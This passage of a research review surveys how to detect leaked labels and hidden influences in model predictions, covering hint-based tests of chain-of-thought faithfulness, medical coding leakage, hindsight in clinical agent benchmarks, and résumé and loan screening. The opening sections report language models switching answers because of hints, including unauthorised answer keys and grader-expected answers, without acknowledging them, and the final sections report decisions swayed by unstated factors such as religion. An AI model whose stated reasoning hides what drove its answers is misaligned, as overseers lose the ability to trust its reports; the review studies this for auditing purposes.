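| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

As measured by the Claude judge, rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 2025 figure. Young attributes that gap mainly to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment, so it is not good evidence that models have become more open about hints.

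The choice of judge also matters. With the professor hint, for example, a model's reasoning can mention the professor but argue for the answer on other grounds. The phrase search counts any such mention, whereas the Claude judge was asked whether the answer depended on the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), this choice changed both the rates and the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by the other.

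A reviewer who sees only the final answer will often miss an acknowledgment of the hint in the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 switches and found that only the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of them. In another 11.8%, neither the reasoning nor the answer did. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found that gpt-oss-120b acknowledged hints in its reasoning in 93% of cases and in its final answers in none.

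The test can select cases in which the hint had no effect. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, so some answers may have switched to the hinted one through ordinary variation. Reasoning that omits the hint is accurate in such a case, but the test counts it as a failure.

### Does leaving out the hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Researchers call reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to the early hint studies in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that the test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A short text cannot describe everything that happens inside a large network, so it may leave out the hint and still report other parts of the process correctly.

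Across three small models, at least 80% of switches failed the hint test in every setting. Two other tests were then applied to the failures. The first replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. The second made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For one Llama model, at least half of the testable cases contained a step that affected the answer.

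These results show that the written reasoning can influence the answer, but not that it reveals why the model chose that answer. Suppose a low rating leads a model to write a critical account of an applicant's essay, and that account then leads it to reject the applicant. The reasoning would pass both tests, but a reader would attribute the rejection to the essay and miss the effect of the rating.

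Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 responses per question. If $n$ of them switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen switches mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over questions. With the professor hint, this reached about 90% for a small Gemma model at $k=16$. The other two small models stayed below 50%.

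This measure can never fall as $k$ grows, so the rise is weaker evidence of incompleteness than the researchers suggest. A model that mentions the hint in a random 10% of its responses would score about 81% with 16 attempts, but a reviewer reading one response would still miss the hint 90% of the time. The difference between hints is better evidence. With the metadata hint, extra attempts made little difference to the small models' scores, so something other than limited space must have kept the hint out of their reasoning. A larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, mentioned it more often with more attempts.

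Their last experiment split the hint's effect on the answer into two parts. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ the reasoning written without the hint, and $c_h$ the reasoning written with it. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\big],\qquad \text{indirect effect}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\big].$$

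The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning. The indirect effect comes from swapping in the new reasoning without showing the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models and often about as large as the direct effect, even though the new reasoning never mentioned the professor. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was generally larger. The researchers say this hint encourages the model to justify an answer it already has.

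A rating in its own field is more like the metadata hint than the professor's opinion, so the reply is weakest in the case closest to a leaked score. The language model that judged which responses left out the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so its labels are also in doubt. When the researchers repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests using only responses that contained none of the hint's words, their conclusions held.

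Zaman and Srivastava still consider the hint test a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence. A college needs to know this if it plans to rely on the model's written reasons. It can change the rating, find the applications whose decisions flip, and check whether the reasons for those decisions mention the rating. If they don't, the college can't use the reasons to rule out reliance on the rating, whether the reasons are unfaithful or merely incomplete.

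## Medical prediction: codes, questionnaire totals and case summaries

Hospital staff write much of a patient's record after they know how the case turned out, so a model trained or tested on the finished record can receive the outcome along with the evidence. Medical data sets can also contain labels computed from the inputs, and a model can rely heavily on one field even when nothing has leaked.

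### Diagnosis codes assigned after discharge

After a patient leaves hospital, coders read the signed notes and record each diagnosis as a code from the International Classification of Diseases, mainly for billing. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well these codes alone predict whether the patient died during the stay.

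The study used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, of which 2% ended in death. The models received only the codes, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. On patients who were not in the training data, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, and two kinds of tree-based model reached 0.971 and 0.973. Published models that used the same database and many more kinds of input had done worse.

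The most influential codes explain why. The table gives their odds ratios from the logistic regression. An odds ratio is the factor by which a code multiplies the odds of death when the other codes stay the same.

| Code | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160–302 |
| Brain death | 113 | 13–948 |
| Encounter for palliative care | 98 | 83–116 |
| Ruptured abdominal aneurysm | 31 | 15–65 |

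The average odds of death were about 1 to 49. Multiplying those odds by 98 gives 2 to 1, so a palliative care code could raise a patient's predicted risk from 2% to 67%. Brain death is a form of the outcome being predicted. Patients often receive palliative care because their doctors expect them to die, so the code reflects the doctors' own prediction. One of the tree-based models also gave some weight to a code for a scratched cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff document minor problems when a patient has nothing worse, which would make the code a sign of stability.

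To find out how common the practice is, the team reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the current admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used that admission's codes as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns against this. The researchers suspect the problem is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, but acknowledge that they have no evidence for this.

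Training models on the suspect columns alone and checking when coders fill those columns in exposed the leak. Scoring each code separately could have missed part of the leak, because a rare code gets a low AUROC even if everyone who has it died, as with the body numbers in the *Titanic* records.

The experiment does not show how much any of the 37 published models relied on the codes, since a model with other inputs might use them less. Retraining each model without the codes would help to answer that. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues ran this kind of test on a model that predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. Its inputs included mechanical ventilation, which usually starts only after a patient enters intensive care. Without that input, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and precision, the share of predicted admissions that were correct, fell from 0.49 to 0.17.

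### Why present-on-admission flags do not solve the timing problem

American hospitals flag each diagnosis on a claim to show whether the patient already had the condition on admission. Keeping only the diagnoses flagged as present can still leave the leak in place, because the flag shows when the condition existed, which can be long before anyone knew about it. Under the rules in *Coding*, published by the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), hospitals assign the flags only after they have assigned the diagnosis codes.

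Ramadan and colleagues describe an imaginary patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors later diagnose appendicitis, and the patient develops septic shock, has a cardiac arrest several days later and dies. The septic shock and cardiac arrest began after admission, so their flags would be "N", and a filter would remove them. The appendicitis was there from the start, so its flag would be "Y". A model predicting on arrival would therefore receive a diagnosis doctors had not yet made.

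The present-on-admission flag can also include conditions that began after the time of prediction. CMS counts a condition as present on admission if it exists when a doctor orders the inpatient stay, even if it developed in the emergency department. A cardiac arrest there could therefore pass the filter and become an input to a model that is supposed to make its prediction when the patient arrives.

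Codes from earlier admissions are safer, because a hospital usually knows about a returning patient's diabetes. Even these codes can change during disputes with insurers. Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the prediction time first, then checking whether staff would have known each input by then. They also want papers to state briefly when each type of input becomes available.

Removing diagnosis codes can still leave other columns that leak the outcome. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model that predicts death using data from the first 48 hours in intensive care. Its developers excluded diagnosis codes because the codes had no timestamps. A second audit then found that the previous version of the model had used the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until discharge. Bao and colleagues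 found that clinical modelling agents can bring such columns back when they choose features to raise their scores.

Even if a palliative care order was recorded before the prediction time, a model that uses it may only reproduce the doctor's judgment. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) separates this problem from leakage. Freezing the record at the prediction time keeps out later information, but it does not show that the model would be useful before staff had recognised the problem themselves.

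### Autism screening: a label computed from the answers

A record with no late entries can still reveal the label if the label was computed from the inputs. *Label leakage unmasked* (Ben Ammar and Karamti, 2026) examines a case of this in two public data sets on autism screening. One covers 1,054 toddlers and uses a ten-question checklist, Q-CHAT-10. The other covers 6,075 children, adolescents and adults and uses a similar questionnaire, AQ-10. Each answer is scored 0 or 1, so the total runs from 0 to 10. The label shows whether a person screened positive, not whether a clinician diagnosed autism. Earlier studies had reported accuracies above 95% on these data.

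Ben Ammar and Karamti compared the label with a cut-off on the total:

| Group and total | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|
| Toddlers, above 3 | 728 | 0 |
| Toddlers, 3 or below | 0 | 326 |
| Older group, 6 or above | 1,804 | 1,076 |
| Older group, below 6 | 0 | 3,195 |

The cut-off reproduces every label for the toddlers but leaves 1,076 exceptions in the older group, so the audit calls the older group's leak approximate. But models that had the total as an input got perfect scores on the two groups combined, which suggests a rule with almost no exceptions. A cut-off of 7 in the older group would explain this if all 1,076 people had a total of exactly 6. A cross-table of labels with one row for each total would show whether they did.

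The researchers then merged the data sets and trained models on three sets of inputs. These are the AUROCs of gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees:

| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Total, ten answers and demographics | 1.000 |
| Ten answers and demographics | 0.946 |
| Demographics only | 0.766 |

Deleting the total was not enough, because the ten answers determine it. Deleting one answer as well would achieve little, because the other nine still determine a toddler's label unless they add up to exactly 3, the only case in which the tenth answer can take the total past the cut-off. An analyst therefore has to remove all ten answers along with the total.

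Surprisingly, the AUROC fell when only the total was missing. Even logistic regression can learn to add up the answers and apply a separate cut-off to each questionnaire, so the recorded answers probably do not match the recorded total in some rows. If so, the figure of 0.946 understates how much a correct set of answers would reveal.

The demographic inputs were age, age group, sex, jaundice at birth and family history of autism. None of them enters the scoring rule, but they do reveal which data set a record came from, because all the toddlers are in one of them. That matters because 69% of the toddlers have a positive label, compared with 30% of the older group. Of the 2,532 people with a positive label, 728 were toddlers, and of the 4,597 with a negative label, 326 were. A model that knew only which data set each person came from would have an AUROC of

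$$\frac12+\frac12\left(\frac{728}{2532}-\frac{326}{4597}\right)=0.61.$$

Further tests support this explanation. When the researchers trained and tested within one data set at a time, the AUROC was 0.615 for the toddlers and 0.733 for the older group, both below the merged figure. Without the two age columns, the merged figure fell to 0.536, close to chance. Almost all the demographic signal therefore came from age. Combining two samples with different rates of positive labels accounts for only part of that signal, since a model could reach 0.733 in the older group without any toddlers to pick out.

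The cross-table was the most useful check in this audit because it exposed the rule without a model. Retraining on smaller sets of inputs showed how much of the performance depended on the rule. Shuffling the age group in a model trained only on demographics lowered its AUROC by 0.194, which pointed to the difference between the data sets. A counterfactual edit that changed the total but not the answers would have shown whether the model with every input used the total or the answers, although the edited records would be impossible.

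These data contain no diagnoses, so no test on them can show whether a model detects autism. Ben Ammar and Karamti cite Sollis, Wall and Washington (2025), who checked models based on Q-CHAT-10 answers against clinicians' diagnoses. When the label is a clinician's diagnosis, the answers are ordinary evidence, provided the clinician did not use them to reach it.

Removing the variables that define a disease does not always lower a model's accuracy by much. In *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, models were 98.75% to 100% accurate with variables from the disease's definition, and 92.5% to 97.5% accurate without those variables and their close substitutes. Even so, the higher figures are not evidence of early prediction. The review found no leaks of later information, but most of the data sets did not record the order of events, so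 there was little chance of finding any.

### HINDAUDIT: case summaries written with the answer known

Free text can also reflect hindsight. Developers often test diagnostic agents on cases taken from discharge summaries, which doctors write when they already know the diagnosis. Sometimes a language model rewrites the summaries first. If the agent orders a test the patient never had, another model, called a simulator, makes up a result, and developers often give the simulator the final diagnosis too.

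*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) introduces HINDAUDIT, an audit that measures how much each step of a benchmark reveals about the diagnosis. It used 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, covering 50 common diagnosis groups. Telling the simulator the diagnosis made its laboratory results at most 1.4 percentage points more revealing, although the simulator had been benchmark developers' main concern. An exploratory test suggested that simulators with access to the full case could still raise the scores of agents that rely on laboratory results.

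The case text had a much larger effect. The researchers prepared four versions of each of 1,053 cases:

- The shortest version gave only the patient's sex and chief complaint, the main reason for the visit.
- A reconstruction of what staff knew on arrival added the triage nurse's measurements, allergies, family history and past illnesses.
- The benchmark summary was a language model's account of the case, written in the style of an existing benchmark and checked by that benchmark's filter for diagnosis names.
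- The discharge history was the part of the discharge summary that comes before the physical examination.

Four language models read one version at a time and chose among the 50 groups of diagnoses. The table shows how often their first choice was correct, averaged over the models, before and after the researchers deleted diagnosis terms from the text.

| Version of the case | Original text | Diagnosis terms deleted |
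|---|---|---|
| Sex and chief complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Reconstruction of what staff knew on arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Benchmark summary | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| Discharge history | 45.3% | 41.7% |

The benchmark summary raised accuracy by about 14 points over the reconstruction, and the discharge history raised it by about 20. Writing style explains little of these gains, because rewriting the reconstruction as a narrative raised its accuracy by only 1.5 points. The gains also depended on the prompt. With a different prompt, one model gained 10 points from the summary and 7 from the discharge history.

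Zhu and colleagues found the gap while exploring the data, so they set 5 points as the gap needed to confirm it before repeating the test on 1,091 cases from other patients. The new gaps were 11 and 18 points. Six agents that could order examinations also scored an average of 7 points higher with the benchmark summary. Their ranking barely changed, so the benchmark may still be useful for comparing agents even though it overstates how well they would do in clinical practice.

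### Why deleting names is not enough, and why placeholders can make things worse

Deleting diagnosis terms lowered accuracy for every version of the text but left the gaps at about 15 and 20 points. Other words also point to the diagnosis. For example, "melena", the medical word for black stools, suggests bleeding in the gut but would not be on a list of diagnosis names.

How an analyst removes the names also matters. Zhu and colleagues trained simple text classifiers on three versions of the same material to predict the diagnosis from words and short phrases.

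| Treatment of diagnosis terms | Benchmark summaries | Discharge histories |
|---|---|---|
| Left in | 49.1% | 55.9% |
| Deleted | 49.5% | 55.8% |
| Replaced with a placeholder | 52.5% | 57.4% |

Replacing the names with a placeholder made the summaries easier to classify than leaving them in, probably because placeholders preserve how often, and where, the writer named the diagnosis. If summaries of heart failure usually name it three times and summaries of chest pain usually do not name it at all, three placeholders suggest heart failure. Using one token for many different terms also makes this pattern easier for a classifier to learn. The choice of method made little difference for the two language models on which the researchers tried both. Those models were not trained on the masked texts, so they could not learn what a placeholder implied.

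### Why the gap is an upper bound on hindsight

The gap between the benchmark text and the reconstruction could come from hindsight, such as a writer choosing the symptoms that fit the known diagnosis, or from ordinary information that the reconstruction lacks. For example, an emergency doctor asks when the symptoms began and what they are like, but MIMIC-IV has no emergency doctor's note from the time of arrival.

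Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented patient. Her triage record lists "weakness", while her summary includes two days of black stools and daily ibuprofen, which together suggest bleeding in the gut. If she told the first doctor about both, they are fair evidence. But the staff might have learned about them only after finding the bleed. The summary would be the same in either case, so the researchers treat the whole gap as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight.

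The bound is approximate because the reconstruction took past illnesses from the discharge summary. The baseline may therefore also contain some information learned later, which would make the gap too small. This is probably a minor problem, since sex and chief complaint alone gave almost the same accuracy.

The largest gains were for conditions that doctors usually confirm with a scan or procedure, such as a blocked intestine (48 points) and a hernia (45 points). There was no gain for headache or nausea, where the complaint is nearly the same as the diagnosis. Hindsight would produce this pattern, but a good interview on arrival could too.

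HINDAUDIT measured the effect by swapping whole versions of the same case, which is a large counterfactual edit. Smaller edits would show which details matter. For example, an analyst could add "black stools" to the triage text and see how often the diagnosis changed. Finding out when the staff learned about the stools would still require notes written at the time of arrival.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) gives clinical models the complete record, asks for a decision as of an earlier point in the record, and counts the decisions whose written reasons explicitly rely on later evidence. This count is a lower bound, because a model can use later evidence without mentioning it.

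### Discharge plans in clinical notes

Notes from before the prediction time can also give away the outcome, because staff write down what they have already decided to do. *From Sentiment to Signal* gives the example of notes about comfort care or family meetings shortly before a death. The paper recommends repeating the analysis without the last 24 and 48 hours of each admission, but acknowledges that those hours may contain the most important signs of decline.

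Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, predicted whether patients would go home the day after planned spine surgery, a task for which that remedy would remove most of the evidence. They filtered the notes by date, trained a language model on the rest, and used SHAP to score each word. Words about discharge were repeatedly among the strongest reasons for predicting that a patient would go home.

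The researchers then masked words that had extreme attribution scores and appeared on a prepared list of discharge terms. After retraining on the masked notes, the model's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85. It found 57% of the next-day discharges, down from 68%, but its probabilities became more accurate.

As with the employment tribunal claims, the small drop is ambiguous because the model may have switched to hints that were not on the list. The masking also replaced each listed word with a mask token, and HINDAUDIT found that a model trained on such text can learn from the tokens themselves. Deleting the words would have been a cleaner test.

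The date filter may have caused a leak of its own. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For patients who stayed longer, they excluded notes from the day before discharge onwards, so someone who left on the fifth day after surgery could have notes from the first three days. A phrase such as "second day after surgery" would then show that the patient had not gone home the next day. This rule can't be applied in real use because it requires knowing when the patient will leave. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a similar leak in sepsis prediction data, where records stop at onset for patients with sepsis but cover the whole stay for other patients. A safer rule would use the same cut-off for every patient, such as midnight after surgery.

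Cho and colleagues also combined the notes with other hospital data. After masking, three of the four combined models predicted that no patient would go home the next day. The researchers attribute this to the masking, but the masked and unmasked results seem to come from different mixes of patients, which may explain the change instead. When a model predicts "stays" for everyone, its accuracy equals the share of patients who stayed, which was 96% here. In the unmasked comparison, only 78% stayed.

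In this study, attribution detected the leak by drawing attention to words that the date filter had let through. The masking step removed only words on the prepared list, so it could not remove an unexpected cue. Counterfactual edits would have shown how much the words affected the original model's predictions. An analyst could delete "home tomorrow" from a note, or add it to the note of a patient who stayed, and record the change in the predicted chance of discharge.

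If a surgeon writes "home tomorrow" on the day of the operation, that note is available at prediction time, and a manager forecasting how many beds will be free should use it. But the note is a poor basis for a model meant to judge independently whether the patient is ready to leave.

### Emergency triage: one legitimate field that dominates

A model can also depend heavily on a single field that is legitimate evidence. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six language models on emergency triage, in which a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs care. The models read a conversation between nurse and patient and chose a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Language models generated 425 of the conversations from hospital records, and two clinicians wrote another 50.

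The first four turns of each conversation covered the chief complaint. The models gave an answer after those turns and again at four later points, the last being the end of the conversation. The researchers scored the answers with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises an error by the square of its size:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2E_{ij}}.$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of patients with true level $i$ and predicted level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the predictions were unrelated to the truth. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 with completed hospital records. They scored lower at every point with the conversations, and reading beyond the chief complaint did not significantly improve their scores.

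To locate the evidence that the models were using, the researchers removed or moved parts of the 425 generated conversations:

| Change to the conversation | Effect on agreement with the true level |
|---|---|
| Remove the chief complaint | Changed by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first point, and the change persisted |
| Move the chief complaint to the end | Same as removal until the complaint appeared, then back to the original level |
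| Remove turns from the first half of the later conversation | Almost no change |

The patient states the chief complaint at the start, before anyone has assigned a level, so it is not a leaked summary. The official triage procedure also uses it, together with the first vital signs, to answer its first two questions: whether the patient needs immediate life-saving treatment, and whether the situation is high-risk. The experiment therefore shows that the useful evidence was concentrated in one part of the input, rather than that there was leakage.

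"Anchoring" is also an imprecise term for the result. The complaint was just as useful when it came last, which suggests that its content mattered more than its position. Shuffling the turns changed agreement even after the models had seen the whole conversation, but this may be because a jumbled conversation is harder to follow.

The concentration is still a problem, because the later turns contained information that people could use. Three clinicians judged 50 of the generated conversations, with the option to wait for more turns before choosing an urgency level, and scored between 0.89 and 0.94. The best model scored 0.295 with the same option, and the models generally decided earlier than the clinicians. The clinicians' scores may be higher than they would be with real patients, because the researchers generated the conversations from cases with known urgency levels, which could have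 made the clues unusually clear.

The models did take in information from the later turns. They could infer the chief complaint from them fairly well, and the two models asked to look for warning signs found more of them in the most urgent cases. In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, however, the later turns made the prediction worse. The average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the true level, rose by between 0.74 and 1.82 from the first point to the last, so the typical probability of the true level fell to between a half and a sixth of its earlier value.

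The study relied mainly on removing and moving turns, a method with two limitations. Later turns partly reveal the chief complaint, so deleting the opening removes only some of that information, and the effect of 0.02 to 0.21 may understate how much the models depend on the complaint. Agreement with the true level is also an average, so it can stay the same while predictions improve for some patients and get worse for others.

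Making counterfactual edits and measuring the flip rate would address the second limitation. An analyst could keep a mild complaint, such as a headache, and change one later answer so that the patient also reports sudden weakness on one side. If the predicted urgency rarely increased, the model would be failing to use evidence that should change the decision, even though the field it relied on was legitimate.

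## Hiring and admissions: ratings and summaries written by others

Employers and colleges often add a verdict to an application before anyone makes the final decision. A recruiter rates the candidate, software computes a match score, a language model writes a summary, or a first reader gives the file an overall mark. The person or program giving the verdict has already gone through the file, and a human rater often has a say in the decision too. Like the first reader's mark in the short-story prize, the verdict is usually available at prediction time but not independent of the label.

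Harvard College's admissions records, which became evidence in a lawsuit, show how closely application readers' ratings can track decisions. Harvard rates applicants on academics, extracurricular activities, athletics and personal qualities, with 1 as the top mark. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019), the 7% of applicants with a 1 or 2 in at least three of the four ratings made up 46% of the students admitted. The 73% with at most one rating that high made up 15%. An applicant in the first group was about 30 times as likely to get in. Harvard gave the ratings no fixed weight, but a model trained on them could still predict many decisions without learning anything from the essays.

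### How the wording of a summary changes the score

A written summary is harder to audit than a rating because it mixes facts with a verdict. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Bias in the Tails*. They built 1,073 synthetic résumés from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations and paired them with real job adverts. Four language models summarised each résumé under eight names that suggested different races and genders. The first three sentences of a summary could state only facts from the résumé, and the fourth explained how the applicant's experience fitted the job. The models had to leave out the name and use neutral pronouns.

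The factual sentences changed little from name to name, but the fourth sentence sometimes changed a lot. For one chief executive's post, one summary mentioned "the ability to direct staff", while the summary of the same résumé under another name listed "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability". The researchers' classifier for agency, which is how far a text presents someone as taking charge, scored the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90.

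Two of the four models then acted as the hiring manager and scored each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. For each score, they read either the résumé, the fourth sentence alone, or the whole summary. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores for 5,000 groups of eight versions, with summaries written by a Gemma model. The range is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group. The last column covers the 10% of groups whose fourth sentences differed most in agency.

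| What the judge read | Average score | Average range | Range of 2 or more, all groups | Range of 2 or more, most varied wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6 | 0.53 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Fourth sentence only | 6.3 | 0.74 | 14.0% | 33.9% |
| Whole summary | 7.0 | 0.47 | 5.9% | 15.2% |

When the wording varied most, a third of the groups had a range of at least two points if the judge saw only the fourth sentence, the evaluative one. Adding the factual sentences halved that share, but it was still twice the 7.2% for résumés. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the evaluative sentence acts as an anchor and partly overrides the facts. However, if 7.2% is the background rate, the facts removed about 70% of the excess over it. With summaries written by GPT-4o-mini, the share was 7.8% for whole summaries and 5.7% for résumés, so little of the effect remained.

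The judge that read the whole summary did not have the résumé, so the experiment does not show whether an enthusiastic sentence would still raise the score if the judge could check it against the résumé.

Replacing the résumé with a summary also raised the average score by 1.4 points, and by 2.2 points when GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary. The fourth sentence can't be the only cause, because adding the factual sentences raised the score further. An employer that chose its cut-off using résumés and then switched to summaries would let many more applicants through.

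Comparing group averages would not reveal the instability. When the judge read résumés, which included the name, average scores differed by up to 0.17 points between the eight race and gender groups. When it read summaries, the largest difference was 0.04. Individual applicants' scores still depended on how the summary was worded, and much of that variation was chance. Of the groups with extreme differences between names, 72% to 88% also had extreme differences when the model summarised the same résumé twice under the same name.

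### How many decisions change when only the presentation does

As with the medical exam questions, rewording an application can change a model's decision even when the facts stay the same. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured how often this happens in résumé screening. They invented two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each of 17 occupations. They wrote five versions of each résumé: as bullet points, with redundant padding, as paragraphs, in polished AI-style prose, and with the jumbled layout that file conversion can produce. A program rejected any version that lost a required fact or gained a skill.

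Each model scored the résumés one at a time, and the résumé with the higher score won each pairing. Validity is the share of pairs in which the winner was the candidate designed to be stronger. The flip rate is the share of pairwise decisions that changed when both résumés went from bullet points to another style.

Llama-3.1-8B had the highest validity of the language models, 0.781, but 29.6% of its decisions flipped. In the main comparison, the language models' flip rates ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%. Chen and Xiao point out that a flip is a sign of instability and not necessarily an error, since it can correct a mistake.

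Some of these flips were close calls. In each occupation, 3 of the 15 possible pairs matched equally qualified candidates, and a change from a tie to a narrow win counts as a flip. But both résumés in a pair received the same treatment, so any general bonus for polished prose cancelled out. The flip rate could be higher when only one of the two candidates has polished their résumé.

Suppose an employer reverses candidates' ratings and 30% of Llama's pairwise decisions change. Rewriting the résumés changes about as many (29.6%), so the flip rate alone would not be evidence that the model relies on the rating. The 29.6% figure doesn't carry over to other models or to yes-or-no decisions, and the models in this audit were small. An analyst should measure the background rate with the same model, prompt and type of decision as the edit test.

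A low flip rate can also hide an effect, as it did with the biographies of professors and nurses. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. The average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time.

### Measuring reliance with randomised profiles

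Editing one field measures the effect of that field alone. To compare many attributes on one scale, researchers can use a full factorial design, which includes a profile for every combination of attribute values. The four crossed versions of the college application are a small example. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, used a much larger one, based on a European freelance marketplace. They combined 10,800 software developer profiles with 16 project descriptions and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate each developer's chance of being hired on a 10-point scale.

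In real files, experienced developers also tend to have better reputations, which makes it hard to tell the two effects apart. In a full factorial design, every level of experience appears equally often with every level of reputation. The effect of giving attribute $j$ the value $a$ is then just a difference between two averages:

$$\hat\beta_j(a)=\bar s_{j=a}-\bar s_{j=\text{ref}}.$$

Here $\bar s_{j=a}$ is the average score of all profiles with that value, and $\bar s_{j=\text{ref}}$ is the average for profiles with the reference value. The reference profile was a strong candidate who matched the project.

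| Change from the reference profile | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Prefers remote work, project is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic-sounding name | about 0 |

These weights describe the model's behaviour well, since a simple sum of them accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Having no reputation lowered a developer's score about half as much as having too little experience.

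Reputation is the closest thing in this experiment to a rating by others, because it included client ratings and a platform badge. But clients had rated the developer's earlier projects, not the current application, so reputation is ordinary evidence rather than a leaked verdict. The experiment also combined completed projects, ratings and badges into five fixed bundles, so it can't isolate the effect of the ratings.

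The weights depend on the task. Skills and social background counted for more when the model ranked profiles side by side than when it scored them separately. Averages can also hide differences between groups. Having no reputation lowered scores by nearly 0.07 points more for men with Arabic-sounding names than for other candidates, although the name alone had almost no effect on average.

A design like this could include a recruiter's mark as another attribute. The mark's weight would show, for instance, how many years of experience a good mark is worth to the model.

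### *Biases in the Blind Spot*: automated edits and unmentioned reasons

Someone has to choose which attributes go into a factorial design. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that choice in *Biases in the Blind Spot* and looked for factors that changed a model's decision without appearing among its stated reasons. They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

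The procedure first sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and gives a language model three from each group. That model, which is not given the tested model's answers, suggests factors that might affect decisions, such as gender or formal writing, and describes how to add each factor to an application or remove it. For each factor, the procedure creates two versions of an application, $x^+$ with the factor strengthened and $x^-$ with it weakened or removed. Another model rejects factors whose edits also change something else, which eliminated 42% of the candidates.

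The tested model decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning. The effect of the factor is the difference between the two acceptance rates:

$$\Delta=P(\text{accept}\mid x^+)-P(\text{accept}\mid x^-).$$

McNemar's test determines whether the changed decisions lean one way, with a stricter threshold because the procedure tests many factors. To save money, testing begins with about 200 applications and roughly doubles the sample at each stage. It stops early if the evidence is already overwhelming or if a significant result has become very unlikely. The threshold at stage $s$ is

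$$\alpha_s=2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{t_s}}\right)\right],$$

where $t_s$ is the share of applications used so far, $z$ is the cut-off for the full sample, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small $t_s$ makes the threshold very strict.

The procedure also drops a factor if the model cites it in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications, or in more than 30% of the cases where the edit changed the decision. Repeating a fact from the file does not count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does. The remaining factors influence decisions but seldom appear as stated reasons.

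One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, arguing that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across all the loan applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

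The next table gives the unmentioned effects of gender and race in hiring and admissions, in percentage points. All favoured women or applicants from minority groups. A range means that the procedure found the same kind of effect with several different edits.

| Model | Hiring: gender | Hiring: race | Admissions: gender | Admissions: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 | – | 4.9–5.8 |
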